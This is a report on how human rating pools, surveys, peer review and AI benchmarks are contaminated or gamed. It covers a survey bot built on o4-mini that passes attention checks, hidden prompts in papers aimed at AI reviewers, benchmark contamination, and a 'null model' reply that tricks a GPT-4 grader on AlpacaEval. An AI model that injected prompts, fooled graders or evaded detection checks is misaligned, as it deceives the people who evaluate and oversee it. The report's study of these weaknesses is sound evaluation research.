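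The classifier judged 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46 percent, more likely than not to be machine-written. When the researchers required 98 percent confidence, the number fell to 15, or 33 percent. They also logged keystrokes. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier correctly judged all five to be human-written. The sample was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval around the lower estimate runs from 20 to 45 percent. The researchers also chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the figure is weak evidence about shorter tasks such as picking the better of two answers.

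A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), came within weeks. The researchers gave the same task to 168 Prolific workers, without telling them not to use a language model, and estimated that about a third used one. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined different requests with different obstacles to copying. The table gives the estimated share using a language model in each version.

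| Request to workers | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect (use your own words) | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct (do not use a language model) | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use a model, combined with either obstacle, cut model use by over 40 percent. Each version had only about 80 workers, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable. Of the 31 who showed clear signs of it, such as finishing impossibly fast, only 11 admitted it.

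Preventing chatbot use also had a drawback, because machine-written summaries kept 40 percent of the essential keywords from the original abstract, while human ones kept 31 percent. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer than other human writers. A customer who paid bonuses for quality would therefore have rewarded the workers who used chatbots. The machine-written summaries were also much more alike than the human ones. This is a problem for a rating pool, because raters who consult the same model will tend to agree, and a customer may take their agreement as a sign of careful work.

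### A survey respondent with no person behind it

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether software could complete a whole survey without a human. Westwood's program read each question, sent it to OpenAI's o4-mini model and entered the answer at a human pace. Each run began with an invented person, described by age, education, income and other traits. The program recorded its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent.

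Westwood took 20 attention checks from published research and ran each 300 times. The program failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. Some researchers try to catch AI with tasks that are easy for a model but beyond most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. The program declined these 97.7 percent of the time. A careful analyst might still notice some of its mistakes. It named about 75 percent of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical respondent, and its answers on one personality scale were less consistent than researchers normally accept.

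With one added instruction, the program favoured whichever political party Westwood chose while still reporting the party loyalty of its invented person. Westwood then looked at seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 biased responses would have changed which candidate was ahead. So few would have been enough because the race was close. A two-point lead among 1,600 people is 32 people, so 33 extra responses for the other candidate reverse it, whether they come from software or paid partisans.

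The experiments demonstrated a weakness but did not show that anyone had exploited it. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would also need accounts on a panel and would have to be selected for the survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, make this their main objection. They distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, people who hand a survey link to an AI agent, and agents that maintain their own panel accounts over many surveys undetected. They argue that large-scale contamination would require the third kind, which Westwood's evidence doesn't cover. They also object that nobody could check the results because Westwood withheld the program's code. The journal that had published Westwood rejected their reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

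Two 2026 studies tried to measure how many survey respondents were AI, and got different results. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues surveyed 5,200 people on ten platforms. Their detector flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on MTurk and at most 1 percent on any other platform. The flagged responses were so poor that the researchers suspected they came from older, scripted bots. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that 6 to 41 percent of participants failed their AI-detection tests across seven platforms, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. The failure rate was about 6 percent on Prolific, 10 percent on CloudResearch and 40 percent on MTurk.

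Prolific paid for the study with the lower numbers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study recruited only participants with high approval ratings, and that Prolific has not let outsiders examine the detector. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that five AI agents completed and cleared all 124 that people completed, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform against agents built to evade it. The higher numbers are also uncertain, because a person who relies on a chatbot or answers carelessly might also fail a test for AI. MTurk did badly in both studies, but neither gives much reason to think that autonomous agents had taken over the better panels.

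### Contractors who train and rate commercial models

AI companies use similar pools of workers to label training data and rate their models' answers, and most of what outsiders know about these workers comes from leaks. Landymore (2025), in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale had promised experts in relevant fields, but its internal documents described contributors "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that nobody verified degrees, that many spammers got paid, and that some came back after Scale removed them. One former manager recalled 800 spammers joining a single team.

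A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to "detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents are good evidence that Scale had a serious spam problem, but they don't establish how much of the spam reached Google. Scale also kept spreadsheets that labelled named contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and left them open to the public, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

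The problem persisted in September 2026. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of them said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor who admitted using it shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, replied that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Futurism reports that a Mercor spokeswoman had earlier told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI to rate AI output. None of these sources reports how common the practice is.

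The two projects treated detection software differently. Scale's supervisors were advised to run entries through an AI detector. The OpenAI project's instructions, which Cox obtained, ban such tools as unreliable. Reviewers are to judge the overall pattern instead, including repetitive wording and very fast work, and not to explain their suspicions, because contractors would learn what to hide. Some evidence supports the distrust of general-purpose detectors. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues gave ten ChatGPT summaries to one popular detector, and it recognised six. Their own classifier was right at least 97 percent of the time, but only on the one task they had trained it for. Human judgement has its own problem, because contractors can't easily contest an accusation when no one explains the reasons for it.

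### Peer review as a rating pool

Academic conferences ask researchers to score each other's papers, and the scores affect careers. Reviewers usually work unpaid, so rushing mainly saves them time. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, later reported that it received 19,525 submissions for its 2026 meeting and that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Graham Neubig received wordy peer reviews from the ICLR conference, full of bullet points and requests for unusual statistical analyses. He offered a reward to anyone who would scan all the conference's reviews for AI-written text. Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, did so and classified about 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews, or roughly 16,000, as fully AI-generated, according to a copy of the Nature article *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). The estimate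 depends on one company's software. It also doesn't show how many reviewers broke the rules, because ICLR (2025) allowed them to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The conference warned that reviewers who used the models carelessly could have their own submissions rejected.

Some authors had already tried to exploit AI reviewing. In 2025, readers discovered papers containing instructions, invisible on the page, for an AI reviewer to give a favourable verdict. These instructions can influence a review only if the reviewer gives the paper to a model.

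ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used the same technique against reviewers in 2026. It let reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed limited help, and told each reviewer which applied. The organisers then hid prompts in all submitted papers to help detect reviews pasted from a chatbot. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) says the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, belonging to 398 reviewers who had broken the rules they had agreed to.

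This worked as a deterrent partly because reviewers had their own papers at stake. Each submission had to come with a nominated reviewer, and ICML had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties could have all their own papers rejected. A researcher can't replace a year's work as easily as a dismissed survey worker can buy another account. But the punishment also falls on co-authors who may have done nothing wrong, and hidden prompts don't catch reviewers who read the paper and give a model only their own notes. The Transmitter (2026) quotes Nihar Shah, who led the effort, calling hidden prompts "viable and feasible". It also quotes another researcher, Atito, who thinks they leave the larger problems of peer review untouched.

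ICLR faced a different threat when a software flaw exposed its reviewers' names, giving authors a chance to pressure them. Intelligibberish's *ICLR 2026 Opens in Rio Under a Cloud* (2026) reports that the organisers restored all scores to their pre-leak values, reassigned the affected papers to new supervising editors, and rejected papers whose authors or reviewers had tried to collude.

### Defences against haste and against partisanship

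A rater's motive matters because random votes and partisan votes affect the result differently. Suppose 52 percent of sincere raters prefer System A to System B. If a fifth of the pool chooses at random, A's share falls to 51.6 percent. A still wins, and the customer can make up for the noise by hiring more raters. If instead 5 percent of the pool always votes for B, A's share falls to 49.4 percent and B wins. Hiring more raters doesn't help if the same proportion of them are partisan. Raters who consult a chatbot only want to save time, but if they all use the same model, its biases push their votes in the same direction, as partisanship would.

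Attention checks and questions with known answers are designed to catch people who rush. A partisan who reads every question passes them, as Westwood's program did. Ahler and colleagues found that accepting only workers with more than 1,000 completed tasks improved the data considerably, but this risks a sample of people who are too familiar with surveys. Better pay should also help in principle, but about a third of the Prolific workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues paid £9 an hour still used a language model. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered trial with about 4,000 participants, is designed to test the effect of pay directly.

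Identity checks limit how many votes one person can cast, which helps against both motives. CloudResearch requires a government identity document and a matching selfie on its Connect panel, but concedes that someone with a stolen or compromised account could get through. The trade in MTurk accounts suggests that people would buy such accounts. Identity checks also don't show whether a verified person is writing their own answers or pasting them in. To address this, Prolific added a check for AI-written text in May 2025 and one for automated respondents in February 2026. Bradley, its chief executive, cites 100 percent accuracy in internal tests and offers customers twice the cost of any response found to come from an AI agent. The refund offer is a more useful signal than the accuracy figure because Prolific loses money if it is wrong, although the customer has to detect the agent first.

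Vetted panels charge more per response, but Gordon and colleagues found them the cheapest option after discarding unusable answers. *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, a 2023 comparison, supports the Prolific-funded study on this point. It found that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch gave more meaningful answers than those from MTurk and did better than undergraduates.

The result for undergraduates gives reason for caution about one of the older methods Westwood suggests returning to. Westwood also proposes recruiting people by postal address, which makes it hard for fraudsters to volunteer. Supervising raters in person would stop them from using a chatbot, but it wouldn't change what they want. It is also slow, and Gordon argues that in-person samples are less diverse.

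A small panel of experts is easier to supervise and can judge work that ordinary raters can't. Someone still has to verify the experts, which former contractors say Scale did not do. Each member also has more influence. In a panel of 20, one partisan casts 5 percent of the votes, enough to reverse the result in the example above.

Customers can guard against partisan raters by hiding which system produced which answer, assigning comparisons at random, limiting how many each person rates and excluding people with a stake in the outcome. Hiding names is also a basic safeguard on Arena, where the voters are unpaid volunteers, but it doesn't stop a rater who objects to the whole enterprise. Cox spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes deliberately chose the worst answer to sabotage the models' training. Comparing raters with each other would quickly expose someone who did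 this every time, because they would disagree with the majority far more often than a random guesser. But this contractor did it only sometimes and also chose at random on some tasks, so a customer checking the record would probably conclude that the worker was just careless.

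## Public test sets meet web-scale training, 2020 to early 2025

Kaggle kept the answers to its contests on its own servers, but most of the tests that became standard for language models around 2020 were public, and anyone could download the questions and answers. By then developers were training models on text collected from much of the web, so they could train a model on a test without meaning to.

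### How a test gets into the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident. Researchers post a test on a code-sharing site, papers quote items from it, people discuss it on forums, and a program that collects web pages copies all of this. In 2023 OpenAI left BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, out of its GPT-4 results after finding that parts of it were in the training data.

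Many developers try to prevent this by deleting training documents that share a long run of words with a test item, but the filter misses copies with small differences. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) found solutions to two popular coding tests in the Stack, a public collection of program code, even though its makers had already filtered out matches with both tests. In one copy, a programmer had turned most of the lines into comments.

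Developers can also train on questions that resemble test questions without copying them. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. A developer could generate thousands of problems with the same structure but different names and numbers. A model trained on them would probably do better on GSM8K than on unfamiliar arithmetic, and a filter for matching words might not catch them. Students prepare for exams with past papers in much the same way, so it is hard to say where legitimate practice ends.

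Finally, a developer can deliberately include a test in its training data. In Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, a 2024 interview, Clémentine Fourrier of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, said that some institutions had asked for the hidden answers to GAIA, a test of AI agents. Her team refused. The institutions said they wanted the answers for internal testing, and their requests don't show that anyone trained on them.

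Outsiders can rarely tell these cases apart, because all of them raise the score and most companies don't publish their training data. Even a complete copy of the data wouldn't show why an item was there. Some researchers look for contamination by checking whether a model assigns an unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test item. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (Mathis, 2025) tested several detection techniques on mathematics problems and found that none reliably distinguished contaminated items from clean ones.

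### Fresh arithmetic problems

A better way to measure the damage is to write a new test that matches the old one, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Their employer, Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on annotators in the United States and did not allow them to use chatbots.

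Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps. A second person then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a further audit. The researchers dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. The remaining 1,205 problems form GSM1k.

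The ImageNet researchers had struggled to tell whether lower scores came from overfitting or from a harder new test, so Zhang and colleagues compared the difficulty of their two tests directly. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. People shown one new problem mixed with four old ones identified the new one 22 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also scored similarly on both tests, but this is weak evidence that the tests were equally hard, because one of the models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems on either.

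They then ran dozens of models on both tests with identical settings. These are some of the results.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.8% | 74.8% | −4.0 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
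| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Chance alone can produce a gap of about three points for a single model, so a pattern across a model family is better evidence than one model's result.

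The results also depend on the prompt. With different worked examples before each question, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the drop for one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. The evidence that the leading models' scores drop only slightly is therefore a little weaker than the main results suggest.

The new ImageNet images had left the ranking almost unchanged, but the new arithmetic problems reversed the order of some models. Math-Shepherd, a small model tuned for mathematics, beat Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on GSM8K but trailed it by 7 on GSM1k. None of the models was just reciting answers, though. Phi-2 lost about 6 points on the new problems but still solved half of them.

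A small gap doesn't prove that the training data was clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has trained on some of the test problems.

To look for memorisation, they calculated the average log-probability that each model gave to the text of GSM8K's test questions,

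(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th piece of text and c is the number of characters. Models that found the text more predictable tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had a large drop although its probabilities were fairly low. The Llemma models, whose public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, had almost no drop. The researchers suggest that some developers had trained on similar problems or chosen among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores, which is a form of adaptive overfitting. Neither would require the test itself to be in the training data.

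### Searching the training data for test answers

Riddell and colleagues could examine contamination directly because they chose models with public training data. Pythia and CodeGen-NL were trained on a collection called the Pile, and StarCoderBase was trained on another called the Stack. The researchers searched the code in both collections for the reference solutions to the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and to 500 problems from MBPP, a similar test.

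They compared each solution with every stretch of code of the same length and scored the similarity by counting how many characters would have to change. They then ran a plagiarism detector, which compares the structure of programs and ignores details such as variable names, on the 500 closest matches. They counted a solution as seen if the higher of the two scores reached 100. By this measure, the Pile contained 3.6 percent of MBPP's solutions and 12.2 percent of HumanEval's, while the Stack contained 20.8 percent of MBPP's and 18.9 percent of HumanEval's.

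The largest model in each family did far better on the 10% of problems whose solutions most resembled its training data than on the 10% whose solutions resembled it least.

| Test | Model | Most similar tenth | Least similar tenth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | StarCoderBase-15.5B | 72.0% | 22.0% | 50.0 |
| MBPP | Pythia-12B | 40.0% | 8.0% | 32.0 |
| MBPP | CodeGen-NL-16B | 48.0% | 6.0% | 42.0 |
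| HumanEval | StarCoderBase-15.5B | 75.0% | 31.3% | 43.7 |
| HumanEval | Pythia-12B | 56.3% | 0.0% | 56.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeGen-NL-16B | 62.5% | 0.0% | 62.5 |

These gaps overstate the effect of contamination. A tenth of HumanEval is only about 16 problems, and problems whose solutions are common in public code are often easy. One is to write a program that adds two numbers. The plagiarism detector also made mistakes, such as matching a program that finds the last digit of a number with one that doubles it.

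Comparing two models on MBPP helps separate the effect of leaked solutions from the effect of easier problems. StarCoderBase solved 71.2 percent of the 104 problems whose solutions were in its training data, the Stack, and 33.8 percent of the rest. CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, solved only 11.5 percent of the same 104 problems, below its overall score of 19.6 percent. The 104 problems were therefore not easier in general, and StarCoderBase had probably benefited from seeing their solutions. The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because most of the HumanEval solutions in the Pile were also in the Stack.

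When the researchers removed every MBPP problem with a fairly close match in the training data, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia shrank from 23.8 points to 13.9. The three models stayed in the same order, though three are too few to support a general rule. The study gives no reason to suspect gaming, since programmers often publish solutions to ordinary problems.

### The rise and retirement of the Open LLM Leaderboard

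Zhang and colleagues also tested lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and many did much worse on the fresh problems. Hugging Face had started that leaderboard in 2023 because it did not trust published scores. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, its researchers had tried to reproduce other developers' results and found it nearly impossible. Developers published scores without the code behind them and often used prompts that suited their own models best. Fourrier, the leaderboard's lead maintainer, told Latent Space that changing only the layout of the questions could move scores on MMLU, a popular knowledge test, by 30 points.

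The leaderboard ran every model on the same questions with the same settings, and anyone could submit an open model for free. Its organisers no longer had to rely on developers' reports, but the questions were public, so they still had to trust that developers hadn't trained on them. The stakes soon rose. The site had more than 2 million visitors in ten months, and Fourrier said start-ups sent thank-you messages crediting their rank for a funding round.

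Small models with suspiciously high scores began to fill the top places. In the opening post of a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, a user reported that two popular fine-tuning datasets contained questions from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's tests. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. A maintainer tested the suspect models and confirmed that they were contaminated.

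The contamination spread through merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into a new one, for instance by averaging them. Merging needs no further training, and free tools made it easy. People chose high-scoring models to merge, including contaminated ones, and then merged the results again. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, rishiraj traced many entries back to one suspect model, Marcoroni-7B-v3, which had disappeared from the site while models merged from it stayed on the leaderboard. Another user objected that nobody had proved this model was contaminated. But mlabonne, a well-known builder of merged models, admitted having "inadvertently spread contaminated models" and thought the leaderboard should flag them, including mlabonne's own.

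Much of this contamination was probably accidental. Some users insisted that the flagged models were the best they had tried for dialogue and storytelling, so a model could be a real improvement and still have an inflated score. But the inflation was uneven, and other users complained that contaminated merges were pushing stronger, larger models down the ranking.

The Open LLM Leaderboard's maintainers flagged contaminated models and hid them by default. They lacked the resources to test every model, so they relied on users to report suspicious ones. They also asked builders to label merged models, but fblgit found unlabelled merges among the top 50 (*merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*). Another user, gate369, complained that hiding merges together with flagged models made legitimate merges look bad (*Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM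 Leaderboard Defaults*).

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its leaderboard with six harder ones. It said that models had caught up with human scores on some of the old tests, that others contained errors, and that GSM8K and TruthfulQA had leaked into fine-tuning data. Some models moved as many as 59 places in the rankings, according to the newsletter article *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Contamination may explain part of this movement, but the new tests also measured different skills.

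All six replacements were also available to developers, and contamination soon returned. In *FLAG*, fblgit alleged that a rival's model had been trained on MATH, a set of competition problems. A maintainer thought this was the first such report on the new version. The main evidence was that the model could continue the exact wording of the test questions 38.8 percent of the time, barely more than the 37.5 percent for a related model. The rival then searched its own training data and found much stronger evidence in a public dataset from Nvidia, which contained near-copies of test questions. One asked for the same rearrangement as a test question, but of 3x² + 4x + 5 instead of −2x² + 4x + 5. The rival apologised and accepted the flag.

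The leaderboard's maintainers never found a dependable way to detect contamination. In October 2024 they told InfoQ (2024) that every method had strong limitations. In the thread about the MATH problems, they said they hoped for something better in a third version, but there was no third version. On 14 March 2025 burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, announced that the leaderboard had retired and recommended several specialised leaderboards, so that the field would no longer depend on one company to test every model.

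By then the maintainers had also corrected a large grading error. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that in February 2025 they rescored 3,751 submissions because the grader had rejected correct answers to MATH problems over their formatting. Some models moved more than 200 places. Neither this error nor contamination is an established reason for the closure.

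Hugging Face later launched Community Evals, which lets each dataset host its own leaderboard and collect results from the pages where developers publish their models (Dominguez, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*). This spreads the work, but it brings back some of the reliance on developers' own reports that the original leaderboard had removed.

### Leaderboards scored by another model

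A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but not whether a letter is well written. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University launched AlpacaEval, which used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as the grader. Each model on the leaderboard answered 805 requests, and GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model. A model's score was the share of comparisons it won.

Fourrier told Latent Space that such graders tend to favour long answers, the answer they see first, and answers from models of their own family. On AlpacaEval, a developer could therefore raise a model's ranking by making it wordier. AlpacaEval added a correction for length in 2024. It uses a statistical model to predict GPT-4's choice from the two systems, the difference in length between their answers, and the difficulty of the request. The corrected score is the win rate this model predicts when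 the length difference is set to zero. If a system won 60 percent of its comparisons but the correction attributed 10 points of that to length, its corrected score would be 50 percent.

The correction removed most of the reward for length, but it did not guard against systems that made no attempt to answer the requests. Later that year, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that gave the same reply to every request. The reply imitated the layout of the grader's instructions, which confused GPT-4 about what to compare. The null model gave no useful answers, yet it reached a length-corrected win rate of 86.5 percent, enough to top the leaderboard. The researchers had prepared the reply without using AlpacaEval's requests, so keeping those secret would not have stopped them.

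Anyone who read the null model's output would have noticed the trick immediately, and the experiment did not show that a real competitor had used it. A version added to otherwise sensible answers would be harder to notice. The length bias was a more practical problem, because developers could exploit it unintentionally by choosing whichever version of a model scored best.

### FrontierMath's funder

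Epoch AI kept most of the FrontierMath problems off the web, which protected them from being accidentally copied into training data. But OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark without public disclosure, still had access to them. Even some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

In January 2025 Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch AI said it would hold back the solutions to about 50 problems to check OpenAI's results independently.

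OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored over 25 percent. When Epoch AI tested the publicly released version in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested, and the two tests also differed in computing power and in the selection of problems, so the gap is not good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Holding back solutions improves on a verbal promise, but it protects only a small part of the benchmark, and readers still have to trust Epoch AI to keep those solutions from its funder.

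### Hiding the questions

Some designers put a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every file of a test. Developers can delete any training document that contains it, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. Filtering works only if developers choose to do it and whoever copies the questions also copies the code. BIG-bench had a canary string, but parts of the test still reached GPT-4's training data. CodeSOTA's *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?* notes that anyone can still download tests with this protection.

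Other designers put the test behind a registration page. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, uses one, but Fourrier said the page was mainly meant to keep out automated programs. Anyone who creates an account and accepts the conditions can see the answers.

A private test set gives stronger protection. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k secret, but to test commercial models they had to send the questions to the companies that ran them. They trusted these companies not to train on the questions, but held back a few extra problems in case any did. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95 percent. Publishing the questions would let others check them, but the set could then no longer serve as a secret test.

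Until then, outsiders have to trust the owner. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that only the owner of a private test decides which questions to ask and which models to test. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in some of the models it ranks.

Keeping a test secret can't correct bias in how its questions were chosen. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only expert questions that several selected models had failed. This puts those models at a disadvantage against any new model of equal ability. Hidden tests have nevertheless become the usual recommendation. CodeSOTA lists 13 benchmarks that hide their answers or use live human votes, and considers these the ones whose scores keep their value.

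### New questions, prizes and supervised tests

Benchmark designers who can't keep questions secret can regularly replace them. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming contest problems and records their publication dates, so evaluators can limit a test to problems published after a model's training data ends. A much lower score on these problems than on older ones suggests contamination. *LiveBench* applies the same idea to several subjects and regularly adds new questions.

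Both rely on developers to state correctly when their training data ends, and on new questions differing from old ones in more than their numbers. A question also stays new only until someone trains the next model. Wohnig and colleagues accept that LiveBench's updates slow leakage but rate its protection as partial, and point out that one small team has to keep producing the questions. Without new questions, LiveBench would become an ordinary public test. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with a fixed set of public problems, had contamination trouble by 2026.

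The ARC Prize combines hidden questions with prize money. Its contests use ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles in which a program must work out a rule from a few examples. In the 2024 contest, entrants uploaded their programs to Kaggle, where the programs ran without internet access so that they couldn't send the hidden puzzles to anyone. Winners also had to publish their methods.

These rules don't suit companies that offer their models only over the internet. The organisers test such models on a separate, "semi-private" set, so they have to show the companies the puzzles and trust them not to keep copies. The fully hidden set contained only 100 puzzles, and the organisers acknowledged that contestants had received perhaps 10,000 scores on it over several contests. As Blum and Hardt had shown, scores alone can reveal a lot about a test that small. The organisers introduced a second,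 harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025.

Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a design for testing AI systems more like people taking a supervised exam. Models would run in a sealed environment on unpublished questions. Before each test, the question writers would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, which would reveal nothing about their content but would expose any later change. PeerBench would retire some questions after each round and publish them so that others could check them. The reviewers who run the system would earn a reputation and could lose it for leaking questions or approving bad ones.

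This would replace trust in a single owner with trust in a group, whose members might still collude or have ties to a developer. Companies would also have to let their most valuable models run on a computer they don't control. If they refused and ran the models themselves, the questions would leave the sealed environment, as happened when Scale AI tested commercial models on GSM1k. PeerBench was still a prototype in October 2025.

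## Volunteer votes on Chatbot Arena and how they can be manipulated, 2023 to 2026

Chatbot Arena avoided the problem of leaked test questions by letting visitors supply their own. It started as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened in May 2023 under LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and four other universities. By April 2025 visitors had cast over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

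The voters were unpaid, so they had no reason to rush through tasks as paid raters do. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site's first 240,000 votes agreed well with experts' judgements. They ran the site themselves but also released voting data that outsiders could check.

### From a prompt to a ranking

A visitor types a request, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also choose two models by name to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* says those votes don't affect the ranking.

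A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a score Rᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

If model i is 100 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so its chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64 percent. A lead of 400 points gives 91 percent. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss.

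The leading models' scores usually differ by much less than 100 points. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,539 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,528, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). With an 11-point lead, Carbon should win about 51.6 percent of its contests with Argon. If only votes between those two counted, it would take about 4,000 to distinguish that lead from a tie at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

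Arena's formula uses only the differences between scores. If every developer used the same trick and gained a 30-point advantage from it, the advantages would cancel out and no score would change. Gaming on Arena can therefore only move some models relative to others, whereas on a test with an answer key it can inflate every score.

Arena's designers assumed that voters were curious and sincere, and that anonymity would stop them from favouring a company. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older statement of the site's rules, LMArena said it believed an open site would attract voters who resemble chatbot users in general. It also said it was worried about Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many people.

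### Long answers and neat formatting

Even sincere voters can be swayed by presentation. A long answer with headings and lists can look more thorough than a short one that is just as accurate, and few visitors check every fact. Surge AI complains that the people who run Arena admit that voters prefer emojis and length to substance, and that this rewards "hallucination-plus-formatting". Surge AI sells human ratings, so it has an interest in criticising free ones. But Arena evidently thought the effect was large enough to correct for, using an adjustment it calls style control.

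Style control adds a term for presentation to the Bradley-Terry formula. In its simplest form, with a single measure of style,

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ − b·d)/400)),

where d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer the first one is, and b is the number of points that voters give for each unit of that difference. The computer estimates b from the votes at the same time as the scores. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of its contests with a rival, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. If the estimate attributes 40 of those points to longer answers, the style-controlled lead is 30 points, and the model would be expected to win 54 percent of contests between answers of equal length.

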